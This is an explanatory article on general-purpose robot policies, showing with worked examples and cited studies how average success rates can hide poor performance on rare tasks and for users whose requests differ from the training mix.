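# Worst-task and average performance in robots whose users ask for different tasks

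## One robot policy, many tasks, and users who ask for different ones

A general-purpose robot carries out many tasks using one learned program, called its policy. The policy takes in what the robot observes (usually camera images and the positions of its joints) and an instruction such as "fold the towels", and outputs the robot's next movement. Roboticists train one policy for many tasks because practice at one task can help with similar ones, so the robot may need less data overall. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) describes this potential benefit, but also notes that such policies usually learn easy tasks quickly and hard ones slowly. Someone who buys the robot mostly for a hard task then gets poor performance, even if the robot's average over all tasks is respectable.

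Companies already take orders for machines of this kind. 1X, which has a factory in Hayward, California, makes a humanoid home robot named NEO. An update of 30 April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), put advance orders at 10,000 within five days of the launch, promised the first deliveries for 2026 and gave "a true general-purpose robot" as the long-term aim. At the launch Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, had offered laundry folding, shelf organising, tidying, opening doors to guests and fetching items, for $20,000 or $499 a month. The order page, 1X's *NEO*, is more guarded. There the example of what the robot does on its own is "Get the door", while "Laundry" illustrates a mode in which a 1X employee supervises remotely because the task is complex and the robot does not know it. Early buyers get "basic autonomy". So a buyer who wants doors opened and a buyer who wants laundry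 folded would pay the same price for rather different amounts of robot. (As of 2 October 2026 the company was still taking pre-orders, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.)

### Training a policy and scoring it

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task by steering the robot remotely while a computer records what the robot observes and how the person moves it at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy's numerical parameters until its output on each recorded observation is close to the person's action. The loss measures the remaining mismatch; one simple version is the squared distance between the policy's movement and the person's. For *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) used this method in simulated kitchens. They collected 30,000 human demonstrations, 100 for each of 300 household tasks,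 and trained policies on all of them. The policies take camera images and a written instruction as input.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot, usually in simulation, tries a task over and over, and a reward function written by an engineer scores each step. The return of one attempt is the sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a single point on completion, finishing at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61 and finishing at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the return is higher for faster completion. In the multi-task setting of Corrado and colleagues, each task has its own reward function, starting situations and physics, and the policy's observation includes a label identifying the task. The standard objective is to maximise the average expected return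 across tasks, with every task weighted equally.

The measure that matters to a robot's owner at home is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The owner doesn't see the training scores, loss and return, and they track the success rate only loosely. Loss is an average over recorded moments, so a bad grasp that lasts one second of a one-minute folding job barely changes it, even though the grasp ruins the attempt. Long tasks also offer more chances to fail: if a job has five stages that each work 80% of the time and fail independently, the whole job works about a third of the time. Returns are hard to compare across tasks because their scale depends on how an engineer wrote each reward function. A return of 200 on one task and 50 on another doesn't show which task the robot does better. Success rates share a scale, but they depend on what counts as success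 and on whether a remote human helped, which matters for a product like NEO. The success rates below are for the policy alone, on the complete task.

### The training mix and the user mix

A task mix lists how often each task occurs, as shares that add up to one. The training mix is the task mix in the data or practice from which the policy learns, and the user mix is the mix in one user's requests.

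A task's share of the training data can depend on the length of its demonstrations as well as their number. In RoboCasa365, each task has 1/300 of the demonstrations, but most recordings last between 10 and 60 seconds and a few run beyond three minutes. If training draws recorded moments at random, a task with minute-long demonstrations counts six times as much as one with ten-second demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, Corrado and colleagues describe giving every task the same amount of interaction as the usual practice. Neither convention is based on what people will later want from the robot.

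Take a household robot with three tasks and two owners, Ana and Ben. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Success rate | Training mix | Ana's mix | Ben's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching an item | 95% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Tidying a room | 90% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Folding laundry | 40% | 10% | 5% | 80% |

Ana mostly wants her robot to bring her things, while Ben has small children and a lot of laundry. They own the same model of robot, and it runs exactly the same policy in both homes.

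Write sᵢ for the success rate on task i, and qᵢ for the share of a user's requests that are for task i. A request is for task i with probability qᵢ and then succeeds with probability sᵢ, so the user's overall success rate is

S(q) = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₖsₖ

where k is the number of tasks. For Ben this gives 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.505. The robot fails him about every second time. For Ana the same sum gives 91%, and with the training mix in place of a user mix it gives 88%, which is the figure a developer would probably report.

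Pooling the users hides Ben's low success rate almost as well. Suppose 90% of owners resemble Ana, 10% resemble Ben, and all owners make the same number of requests. The success rate over the whole fleet is then 87%, and a developer who watched only that number would see little reason to worry.

The identity also shows how much a user's success rate falls when her requests shift toward tasks the robot does less well. If Ana shifts ten percentage points of her requests from fetching to folding, her success rate falls by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.40), or 5.5 percentage points, even though the robot's software has not changed.

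Nasiriany and colleagues tested their policies on 50 tasks: 18 that need a single skill, 16 that need a sequence of skills and appeared in training, and 16 that need a sequence and did not appear in training. Their best policy, which they built on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model, had an average success rate of 20.0%. A user would see that rate if they spread their requests evenly over the 50 tasks, with 36% for single-skill tasks and 32% for each of the other two sets. A user who asked only for the single-skill tasks, in equal shares, would see 43.0%. The rate would be 9.6% for the multi-step tasks from the training data and 4.4% for the unseen ones. These rates are also averages over 16 or 18 tasks, so the policy may well do worse on individual tasks.

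The choice between two policies can also depend on the mix of tasks users ask for. In the same experiments, a policy based on π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, averaged 15.0%, compared with 6.1% for an older method called Diffusion Policy. On the unseen multi-step tasks, Diffusion Policy scored higher, at 1.25% compared with 0.7%. A difference of half a percentage point so close to zero is weak evidence, but the policy with the best average is not necessarily the best one for every user.

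### The worst mix is the worst task

Nobody knows in advance what each buyer will ask for. A developer can nevertheless put a floor under every user's success rate. Call the lowest success rate on any task s_min. Then:

1. Every sᵢ is at least s_min and the shares add up to one, so S(q) ≥ s_min × (q₁ + … + qₖ) = s_min for every mix q.
2. The mix that consists entirely of the worst task gives S(q) = s_min exactly.

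The lowest value of S(q) over all possible mixes is therefore the success rate on the worst task, which is 40% in the household example. If better training raised folding to 80% and left the other tasks unchanged, every owner would have a success rate of at least 80%, including owners whose habits are unknown or later change. Ben's success rate would rise from 50.5% to 82.5%, and Ana's would rise by two points.

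Corrado and colleagues use the same equality in their reinforcement learning method. They measure how far the policy's return on each task falls short of a target, and rewrite the largest shortfall over tasks as the largest average shortfall over all task mixes. They then use the mix to set how often the robot practises each task during training. The equality holds under either interpretation of the mix. It also holds for loss, where the worst mix puts all its weight on the task with the highest loss.

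The worst-task floor is arguably too pessimistic, since hardly anyone asks a robot for only one task. Even Ben, an extreme case, gets 50.5% rather than 40%. If the developer knew that no owner would devote more than 80% of requests to folding, the worst permitted mix would be 80% folding and 20% tidying, and the floor would be 50%. Accurate information about users can therefore replace some of the worst-case caution, as long as it stays accurate. The worst-task floor needs no such information, but it does need a complete list of tasks, because it does not cover requests for unlisted tasks, such as ironing, which have no sᵢ. It also assumes that sᵢ is the same for every user, so that folding succeeds 40% of the time for both Ana and Ben.

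### When the success rate itself depends on the home or the owner

Differences between homes can be enough to break the assumption. Suppose the 40% for folding is an average of 60% in well-lit rooms with a clear table and 20% in dim rooms without one. An owner with a dim room and no clear table who asks only for folding gets 20%, well below the supposed floor. This happens because the policy does the same task worse in different surroundings, not because of the owner's mix of tasks. Roboticists call this problem generalisation to new environments. In its 2025 announcement of *π0.5*, Physical Intelligence described it as the biggest challenge in robotics.

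Recent results suggest that the problem is large and that the remedy need not involve changing the task mix. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News reported that the robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. Figure ran the tests itself, so the results deserve some caution. But it held the task-specific training data constant, so the gain came from broader experience rather than more practice at the tasks the robots did badly.

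In simulation, an experimenter can separate the effects of task and surroundings more cleanly by changing the kitchen and keeping the task the same. RoboCasa365 has 2,500 training kitchens, which combine 50 floor plans from real American homes with 50 styles of furnishing, and another 10 kitchens with different layouts and furnishings. Nasiriany and colleagues tested the policies in the training kitchens in the experiment with the 20.0% average, so new surroundings do not explain the low scores on multi-step tasks. Where both problems are present, a developer can track each combination of task and type of home separately, but this makes the list of cases much longer and leaves fewer trials for each.

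Owners can also disagree about what the task is. Ana wants shoes in the closet and Ben wants them by the front door, but both say "tidy up the shoes". If the policy always uses the closet, it succeeds every time for Ana and never for Ben. If it picks between the two places with equal probability, it succeeds half the time for each. When its inputs are the same in both homes, it cannot do better than this for whichever owner it serves worse. Giving shoe-tidying more weight in training cannot help, because the policy already carries shoes well.

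It lacks information about the owner, which a more specific instruction or training in the owner's home could supply. The start-up Flourish Robots has chosen training in the home for its wheeled household robot, Flourish 1. According to Digitec's September 2026 article *Flourish 1*, the owner sets out the steps of a chore in an app and then guides the robot through it several times by smartphone, which the manufacturer expects to take about 30 minutes. About an hour later, the robot should be able to do the chore that owner's way. It cannot yet fold laundry, so this training would not solve Ben's problem.

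## Why training for the average leaves some tasks badly served

Real policies often show the same pattern as the household example, where the task with the smallest share of the training mix also had the lowest success rate. This is partly because they are trained on the average objective, which is to minimise loss, or maximise return, averaged over the training mix. In some cases, though, the average objective is the right one to use.

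### When the average is the right objective

The deployment mix is the mix of tasks that all users together request. If it matches the training mix, and the developer cares only about the total number of completed tasks, the policy with the highest average success rate is best. A company that runs its own robots in a parcel depot might fit this description quite well, since a dropped parcel costs about the same whatever its shape.

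For a household robot, the same rule can favour a policy that is much worse for Ben. Suppose the developer could ship either the policy described earlier or a second one that succeeds at 88% of fetching, 84% of tidying and 70% of folding. On 1,000 requests in the proportions of the training mix, the first policy completes 880 and the second 850, so the first is better if only the total counts. But the second would raise Ben's success rate from 50.5% to 73% and lower Ana's from 91% to 86%. A developer who prefers the second policy must either care how successes are divided among users or expect the mix of requests in deployment to differ from the training mix. The deployment mix can also shift on its own if owners like Ben return the robot.

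There is also a harmless case in which the training mix makes no difference. Write θ for the policy's parameters, pᵢ for the share of task i in the training mix, and Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on that task. The average objective is

L(θ) = p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + … + pₖLₖ(θ)

If some θ is the best possible for every task, it minimises this sum whatever the shares are, provided none of them is zero. A small share therefore does harm only in combination with another problem. Two tasks may need different values of the same parameter, the demonstrations may be too few to show what a task requires, or the policy may learn behaviour that works for the common tasks and fails for the rare ones.

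### Compromise between tasks that share a parameter

Take a policy with a single adjustable number, x. The loss on task A is x², so A needs x = 0. The loss on task B is (x − 1)², so B needs x = 1. With a training mix of 90% A and 10% B, the average loss is

L(x) = 0.9x² + 0.1(x − 1)²

The average loss over the training mix, 0.9x² + 0.1(x − 1)², has slope 1.8x + 0.2(x − 1) = 2x − 0.2, so it is lowest at x = 0.1. There the loss is 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B, and the average is 0.09. A user who asks for 10% A and 90% B has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, about eight times as much. Setting x to 0.5 would give every user a loss of 0.25, but training for the average does not lead to this setting because 0.25 is more than 0.09.

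If B's share is p instead of 0.1, the minimum is at x = p, the loss on B is (1 − p)² and the average loss is p(1 − p). When p falls from 10% to 1%, the average loss, which is the developer's headline figure, drops from 0.09 to about 0.01, even though the loss on B rises from 0.81 to 0.98. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so ten times as much data in the original proportions would leave x at 0.1.

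Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, proved a general version. In their model the policy multiplies what it observes by one parameter θ and adds random noise. The data contain k behaviours; behaviour i has its own best parameter θᵢ and makes up a share ρᵢ of the data. If the observations have the same average size for each behaviour, standard imitation learning arrives at

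θ = ρ₁θ₁ + ρ₂θ₂ + … + ρₖθₖ

With best parameters 0 and 1 and shares 0.9 and 0.1, this is the x = 0.1 of the example.

The result for neural networks is weaker. Because the loss can't be negative, a behaviour's contribution ρᵢLᵢ can't exceed the average loss L, so its own loss Lᵢ is at most L/ρᵢ. In the example this limit is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, close to the actual 0.81. For a behaviour with 3% of the data, the limit is about 33 times the average loss, though the actual loss may be far lower.

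A real policy has millions or billions of parameters and receives an instruction, so in principle it can behave as if x were 0 for one task and 1 for another. How much compromise remains has to be measured. In *MorphAct* (2026), a single training step on one task raised the loss on batches from between 22 and 46 of the 64 other tasks, though the effect of a full training run may differ. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) reports a milder effect. Adding up to nine training sequences of a wiping task to nine of a repositioning task did not interfere with repositioning, but more repositioning data caused a modest, statistically significant rise in the prediction error on wiping.

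The size of the network probably matters too. In *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*, Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 demonstrations for each of seven simulated pick-and-place tasks and 50 for each of the other tasks. They trained networks of 3.1, 19 and 56.7 million parameters. When training drew demonstrations at random, a network with limited capacity failed to generalise to any task, common or rare. This suggests that a developer who shrinks a policy to fit a cheaper computer inside the robot should test all the tasks again.

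### Too few demonstrations to learn the task

A policy can also fail at a task that doesn't compete with any other, because the task has too few demonstrations. Five demonstrations of putting a bottle on a rack show the bottle in five positions, and the policy has to generalize to all the others. Robot datasets often have many demonstrations for a few head tasks and few for each of many tail tasks, so this problem mainly affects the tail tasks.

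*FOMI* (2026) trained π0.5 on tasks that require careful contact with objects, using demonstrations recorded without a robot. The average success rate was 42.0% with 25 demonstrations per task, 59.1% with 50, and 78.4% with 100. With 25 demonstrations recorded by steering the robot, it was 70.5%, so changing the kind of demonstration helped about as much as tripling or quadrupling the number.

*The Curse of Precision* (2026) puts the relationship into a formula. On three simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations N:

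failure rate = a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the task. Each doubling of N then cuts the failure rate by the same factor, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 1 and b is 0.5 for two tasks, one with 100 demonstrations and the other with 4. They fail 10% and 50% of the time. Had the demonstrators spent 12 of the first task's demonstrations on the second, the failure rates would be about 11% and 25%. Collecting data in proportion to how often tasks come up can thus leave cheap improvements unmade.

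*RoboManipBaselines* (2025), however, tested three policies on five simulated tasks and found that success often failed to rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. Each policy was trained on one task at a time, and the paper suggests that fairly few demonstrations were already enough. The number of demonstrations a task needs also depends on the method. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) found that when a task has fewer than 10 demonstrations, splitting its trajectory into parts makes learning roughly ten times as data-efficient as training one policy on the whole movement.

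Some tasks are harder than others even when there is plenty of training data. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark for robot hands made up of 50 tasks, each with between 46 and 463 training demonstrations. The best policy trained on all 50 tasks succeeded 29.1% of the time. Tool use and precise fitting remained almost unsolved, and the gaps between kinds of skill persisted after the researchers adjusted for the number of demonstrations and how long a human took.

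A shortage of data is hard to distinguish from compromise between tasks, because a task that loses demonstrations usually also loses its share of the dataset. Parekh and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position; an unbalanced one had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others, so the total stayed at 63. In a second experiment, with drawers and sliding doors, they changed the split from 15 demonstrations of each behaviour to 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained on each dataset ten times, and the success rate on the underrepresented behaviour dropped significantly in all five cases. A smaller dataset can't explain the drop, because the total stayed constant. But the block experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour suffered from having 9 demonstrations instead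 of 21, or from having a seventh of the data instead of a third.

### Habits from head tasks

Neither explanation predicts what the robot will do when it fails. An arm that can't locate the bottle often does something it has practised a lot, though it might also wander about.

A policy can do well on the average objective while ignoring its instructions. For example, two tasks might take place in the same scene and be distinguishable only by the instruction, with 20 times as many demonstrations of the head task as of the tail task. A policy that ignores the instruction and always performs the head task matches 20 of every 21 demonstrations, or 95%. Learning to use the instruction can improve only the remaining 5%. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the same policy would match only half of them, so learning to use the instruction would help much more.

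Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, built this situation in simulation. They placed one object to the left of a container and another to the right, at equal distances. The head task was to move the left object and the tail task was to move the right one, with the same starting position and procedure. They fixed the number of head demonstrations and removed tail demonstrations until the ratio between them was 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. Then they gave each policy the tail instruction and looked at the probabilities it assigned to its next movement. If P_H is the total probability of moving clearly left and P_T of moving clearly right, their score is

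HPS = P_H / (P_H + P_T)

A policy that assigns 30% to moving left, 20% to moving right and the rest to negligible movements scores 0.6. A score of 0.5 means no preference between left and right. Under the tail instruction, a good policy should score near 0.

As the imbalance grew, the score rose and the arm more often moved first toward the head-task object. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two objects, the preference reversed, so a general bias toward the left can't explain it. Masking the parts of the image most relevant to the instruction pushed the predictions further toward the head task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rare task lost demonstrations as the imbalance grew, so its own data shortage contributes to the result. But a policy that merely lacked data would presumably go left and right about equally often, so the shortage alone probably doesn't explain the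 preference.

Larger policies also often perform a familiar task instead of the one requested. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on neural networks already trained on images and text. The policies received new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On average, one model, π0.5, carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9%. For another, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The new tasks had few or no demonstrations in those scenes, so they are extreme tail tasks. When the researchers removed the learned task's object from one set of scenes, average success over three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. The familiar object evidently had a strong effect, but 60% of attempts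 failed even without it.

A robot can ignore its instructions with little effect on its average success rate. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received only camera images succeeded at 44.6% of attempts over 24 tasks, against 47.8% for one that also received instructions, because each scene revealed the task. Fang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene. Without instructions, its success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

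Researchers disagree somewhat about whether policies ignore instructions or misuse them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) supports the first description, because the policies performed the original task in nearly all attempts when the experimenters replaced the goal in the instruction. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions did change the behaviour, but only to another demonstrated behaviour that also failed to satisfy the request. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), the experimenters swapped the requested object with another one, and five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old location. In the π family of models, naming a different object did redirect the arm, but to where that object had been during training.

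LIBERO has 50 demonstrations for each task in its standard suites, so giving each task the same number of demonstrations did not prevent the habits that Fang and colleagues observed. The imbalance was within each scene, where a policy had seen only a few of the tasks a user might ask for. A robot that has fetched mugs from a kitchen table a thousand times may fetch a mug when someone asks it to wipe the table, even if it has seen many wiping demonstrations in other rooms.

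### Ten tasks with unequal data

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how performance across a set of tasks changes when most of the tasks lose data. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Core, consists of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO. The balanced dataset has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. For the long-tailed dataset, they kept all 46 demonstrations of the first task and progressively cut the others, down to 5 for the last. They trained MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model that had already learned 90 other LIBERO tasks, once on each dataset. Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same model and demonstration counts. The table shows results for the balanced dataset before each arrow and for the long-tailed dataset after it.

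| Task | Demonstrations | Success, first experiment (%) | Success, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9 → 56.7 | 56.6 → 68.4 |
| 2. Bowl beside the cookie box, onto the plate | 47 → 28 | 78.9 → 60.0 | 78.2 → 49.6 |
| 3. Bowl on the cookie box, onto the plate | 45 → 19 | 63.3 → 45.6 | 72.7 → 62.2 |
| 4. Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 67.8 → 56.7 | 50.3 → 55.2 |
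| 5. Soup into the basket | 47 → 11 | 68.9 → 14.4 | 66.3 → 46.7 |
| 6. Plate to the front of the stove | 39 → 9 | 28.9 → 25.6 | 58.5 → 40.5 |
| 7. Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52.2 → 0.0 | 54.6 → 36.7 |
| 8. Cream cheese into the bowl | 39 → 7 | 41.1 → 2.2 | 48.3 → 10.5 |
| 9. Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 45 → 6 | 30.0 → 4.4 | 56.4 → 38.1 |
| 10. Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 11.1 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 0.0 |

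A developer could correctly average these results in several ways, such as weighting each task by its share of the training demonstrations or weighting all ten tasks equally. The table below also includes averages for two users. One asks for tasks 1 to 3 in 90% of requests and tasks 7 to 10 in the other 10%, and the other does the reverse. Both users spread their requests evenly within each set of tasks.

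| Weighting | Balanced data, first experiment | Long-tailed data, first experiment | Long-tailed data, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training demonstrations | 53% | 42% | 52% |
| All tasks equal | 52% | 27% | 41% |
| User who mostly wants tasks 1 to 3 | 70% | 49% | 56% |
| User who mostly wants tasks 7 to 10 | 38% | 7% | 25% |

In the first experiment, a developer could report 42% success for the long-tailed policy even though it fails on 93% of the second user's requests. With balanced data, the two averages are nearly equal (53% and 52%) because all the tasks have similar shares of the data. The balanced policy's success rate is also lower for the second user, by 32 percentage points, so much of the gap comes from tasks that are harder to begin with. The long-tailed data widened the gap to 42 points, reducing the first user's successful requests by 30% and the second user's by 82%.

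The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, because the long-tailed policy also had much less data and less training. The long-tailed dataset has 154 demonstrations and the balanced one has 435. According to Chen and colleagues' logs, the long-tailed policy trained for 34,622 steps and the balanced one for 100,738. A cleaner comparison would spread 154 demonstrations evenly, about 15 to a task.

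Task 1 kept its 46 demonstrations while its share of the data rose from 11% to 30%. If compromise were the main problem, task 1 should have improved, but in the first experiment it fell from 78.9% to 56.7%, plausibly because tasks 2 and 3 involve the same bowl and plate, so cutting their demonstrations removed useful practice. The three tasks together went from 138 demonstrations to 93. In the rerun, however, task 1 rose from 56.6% to 68.4%, as the compromise account would predict. Chen and colleagues cite such gains as a sign that tasks interfere with one another.

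The two results can't both be typical of this model and dataset. Zhu and colleagues measured each success rate over about 90 attempts, so the chance error in each is around five points, too little to explain a 22-point fall. Differences between training runs might explain it. Chen and colleagues give their number of attempts per task as 675 in one place and 225 in another. (They also report results for π0.5, but label them "synthetic", so only their MiniVLA results serve as a rerun.) It is therefore unsettled whether data for other tasks helps or harms a well-covered task. Success on the tail fell in both experiments. The average over tasks 7 to 10 dropped from 34% to 2% in the first and from 46% to 21% in the second, and neither policy trained on long-tailed data ever got the wine bottle onto the rack.

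Zhu and colleagues also divided each task into approaching the object and everything after that, to see when attempts failed. Across the seven tail tasks, the risk of failing during the approach was about four times as high with long-tailed data as with balanced data. Among attempts that got past the approach, the risk of failing later was about 1.6 times as high. When the task was to put the bowl onto the cabinet, the approach failed in 10% of attempts with balanced data and 93% with long-tailed data. The researchers conclude that scarce data damages the policy's spatial reasoning about where the object is relative to the arm.

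The contrast between 4 and 1.6 overstates the difference a little, because later failures were already common. With balanced data, 88% of the attempts to rack the wine bottle that reached the bottle failed afterwards, so that risk could hardly grow. An approach can also fail without poor spatial reasoning, as when the arm heads straight for the wrong object in Chen and colleagues' two-object test. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that sampling the existing tail demonstrations more often barely changed average success, which suggests that compromise alone does not explain the failures.

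## Deciding which groups to protect

A developer who wants to improve a robot's worst-group performance has to decide which groups to protect. A group is any set of cases on which the developer tracks the robot's performance separately. It can be a task, such as folding laundry, or a set of users with similar requests. It can also be a set of cases that nobody has labelled, such as homes with poor lighting.

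The household example can show how protecting tasks differs from protecting users. The robot succeeds 95% of the time at fetching, 90% at tidying and 40% at folding. The example now includes a third owner, Carla, who mostly wants tidying.

| Owner | Fetching | Tidying | Folding | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 25% | 5% | 91% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50.5% |
| Carla | 20% | 60% | 20% | 81% |

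Ben is the worst-served owner, but like every owner he does at least as well as the worst task's 40%.

Suppose the developer wants every group to reach 60%. If the groups are tasks, folding has to improve from 40% to 60%. If the groups are the three owners, only Ben is below the target, and he reaches it once folding succeeds 52% of the time (0.185 + 0.80 × 0.52 = 0.60). If Ben weren't a customer, folding wouldn't have to improve at all. Protecting known user mixes therefore takes a smaller improvement than protecting every task, and the difference is largest when no owner depends heavily on the worst task.

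The owners' floor also holds for any blend of their task mixes, such as a home where Ana and Ben each make half the requests, but not for a new owner who wants only folding and would get 52%.

User groups have another advantage if the developer measures each owner's success directly instead of calculating it from the task rates. The measurements then reflect the effects of Ben's dim laundry room and his opinion about where shoes go, which an average over all folding or all shoe-tidying would hide.

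### Estimating a user mix from request logs

The simplest estimate of a user mix is each task's share of the user's logged requests. If 16 of Ben's first 20 requests are for folding, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. If he divides his other requests evenly between fetching and tidying, the robot's success rate on his requests could be from 44% to 62% over that interval. The developer would need about 250 requests to estimate the folding share to within five percentage points.

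A short log is even less informative about rare tasks. Ana asks for folding 5% of the time, so there is a 36% chance that her first 20 requests include no folding. An owner whose first 20 requests include no folding could plausibly ask for it as much as 14% of the time.

One remedy is to add imaginary requests to an owner's real ones, in the proportions of the pooled mix. If 90% of owners resemble Ana and 10% resemble Ben, folding makes up 12.5% of all requests. Adding ten imaginary requests in these proportions to Ben's 20 real ones lowers his estimated folding share from 80% to 57.5%. This probably helps for most owners, but it understates the needs of unusual ones, whom the developer is trying to protect. A more cautious developer would plan for every mix in Ben's interval, which gives a floor of 44%. For an owner with no requests yet, every mix is possible, so the floor is the worst-task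 performance of 40%.

Searching many short logs for the neediest owner also turns up flukes. If 1,000 owners each ask for folding 10% of the time, two or three of them will probably have at least 7 folding requests among their first 20. Pooling the logs of similar owners reduces this problem, since 50 owners with 20 requests each supply 1,000 requests.

A longer log can still misrepresent what an owner needs. Requests come in bunches, as on laundry day, so 20 requests contain less information than 20 independent draws. More seriously, an owner who has watched the robot drop three shirts may stop asking it to fold. The log then shows few folding requests because the robot folds badly. To detect this, the developer would have to ask owners which chores they still do themselves.

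### How much people differ in what they want

Surveys can reach people who don't own a robot yet. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed to base the simulated benchmark in *BEHAVIOR-1K* on what people want robots to do. They recruited 1,461 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 50 ratings on a ten-point scale for each of about 2,000 activities. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest and playing games scored lowest. The benchmark's 1,000 activities include the 909 with the highest scores.

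The scores had a Gini index of 0.158, which means that two activities picked at random differ, on average, by about 32% of the mean score. Li and colleagues describe this dispersion as large, but it is calculated from each activity's average rating, so it doesn't measure how much respondents disagreed. Cooking could have the same average if everyone rated it in the middle or if half the respondents loved it and half hated it.

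The survey can't show much about disagreement between individuals either. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed the data, counts 1,949 participants and reports that each rated 50 of the roughly 2,000 tasks. If tasks were assigned at random, two participants had only about 1.25 tasks in common on average.

Larger groups are easier to compare. Ray and colleagues sorted the tasks into broader activities and found that men ranked laundry and sewing higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs, garden care, and heating and cooling higher. Each group gave the higher rankings to activities on which it spent comparatively little time. Only about 2% of the participants, 39 people, had high incomes, so the study provides little evidence about that group.

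They also compared the ratings with a national survey of how Americans spend their time. Time spent on an activity did not predict the desire to automate it (rank correlation 0.03), but people tended to want a robot for activities that made them less happy (−0.36). Preparing food and drink took the most time of any household activity but ranked last in the desire for automation. A developer therefore can't safely use the hours people spend on chores to estimate the mix of tasks each user will ask for.

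Individual disagreement is clearer in Patel and Chernova's interviews for *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024). They asked five adults aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For each task, the person chose whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone. Cohen's kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two people would give the same answer by chance for 40% of tasks, a kappa of 0.23 would mean they agreed on about 54%.

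One person trusted the robot to mix cake batter from a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and preferred to do it without help. A few general rules couldn't capture the answers, since covering 100 scenarios would have taken 76.5 rules on average. But Patel and Chernova trained a model on 40 of a person's answers, and it predicted the right response to other tasks 71% of the time, so a developer might be able to guess which untried tasks an owner would delegate.

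Five people are too few to measure how much a population varies, and neither the survey nor the interviews recorded how often people would request each task. Still, the low agreement makes it risky to assume that all owners would request roughly the same mix of tasks.

### Groups that are too coarse, too fine or overlapping

The average for a broad group of tasks can hide poor performance on a smaller group within it. Suppose a robot succeeds at folding 70% of towels and 10% of shirts. If the test has equal numbers of each, the folding group scores 40%, but an owner who mostly asks for shirts to be folded will see a much lower success rate.

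*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) discusses this problem for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest loss over a fixed list of groups. Group DRO covers changes in the groups' shares but not changes within a group, such as more shirts and fewer towels. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a small group's few training examples misrepresent it. Jo and colleagues therefore also train against shifted versions of each group's examples. They make the permitted shift inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group with 4 examples is allowed five times the shift of a group with 100.

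Dividing the groups more finely reveals poor performance on specific items, such as shirts, but leaves less data for each group. Twenty tasks, five types of home and four sets of users make 400 combinations. If the developer can run 8,000 test attempts, each combination gets 20, and one with 10 successes could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) tested training methods on data from an online shop, where one group had only 20 of the 22,178 users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of that group's recommendations ranged from 0.000 to 0.155 across methods, yet no method differed significantly from ordinary training.

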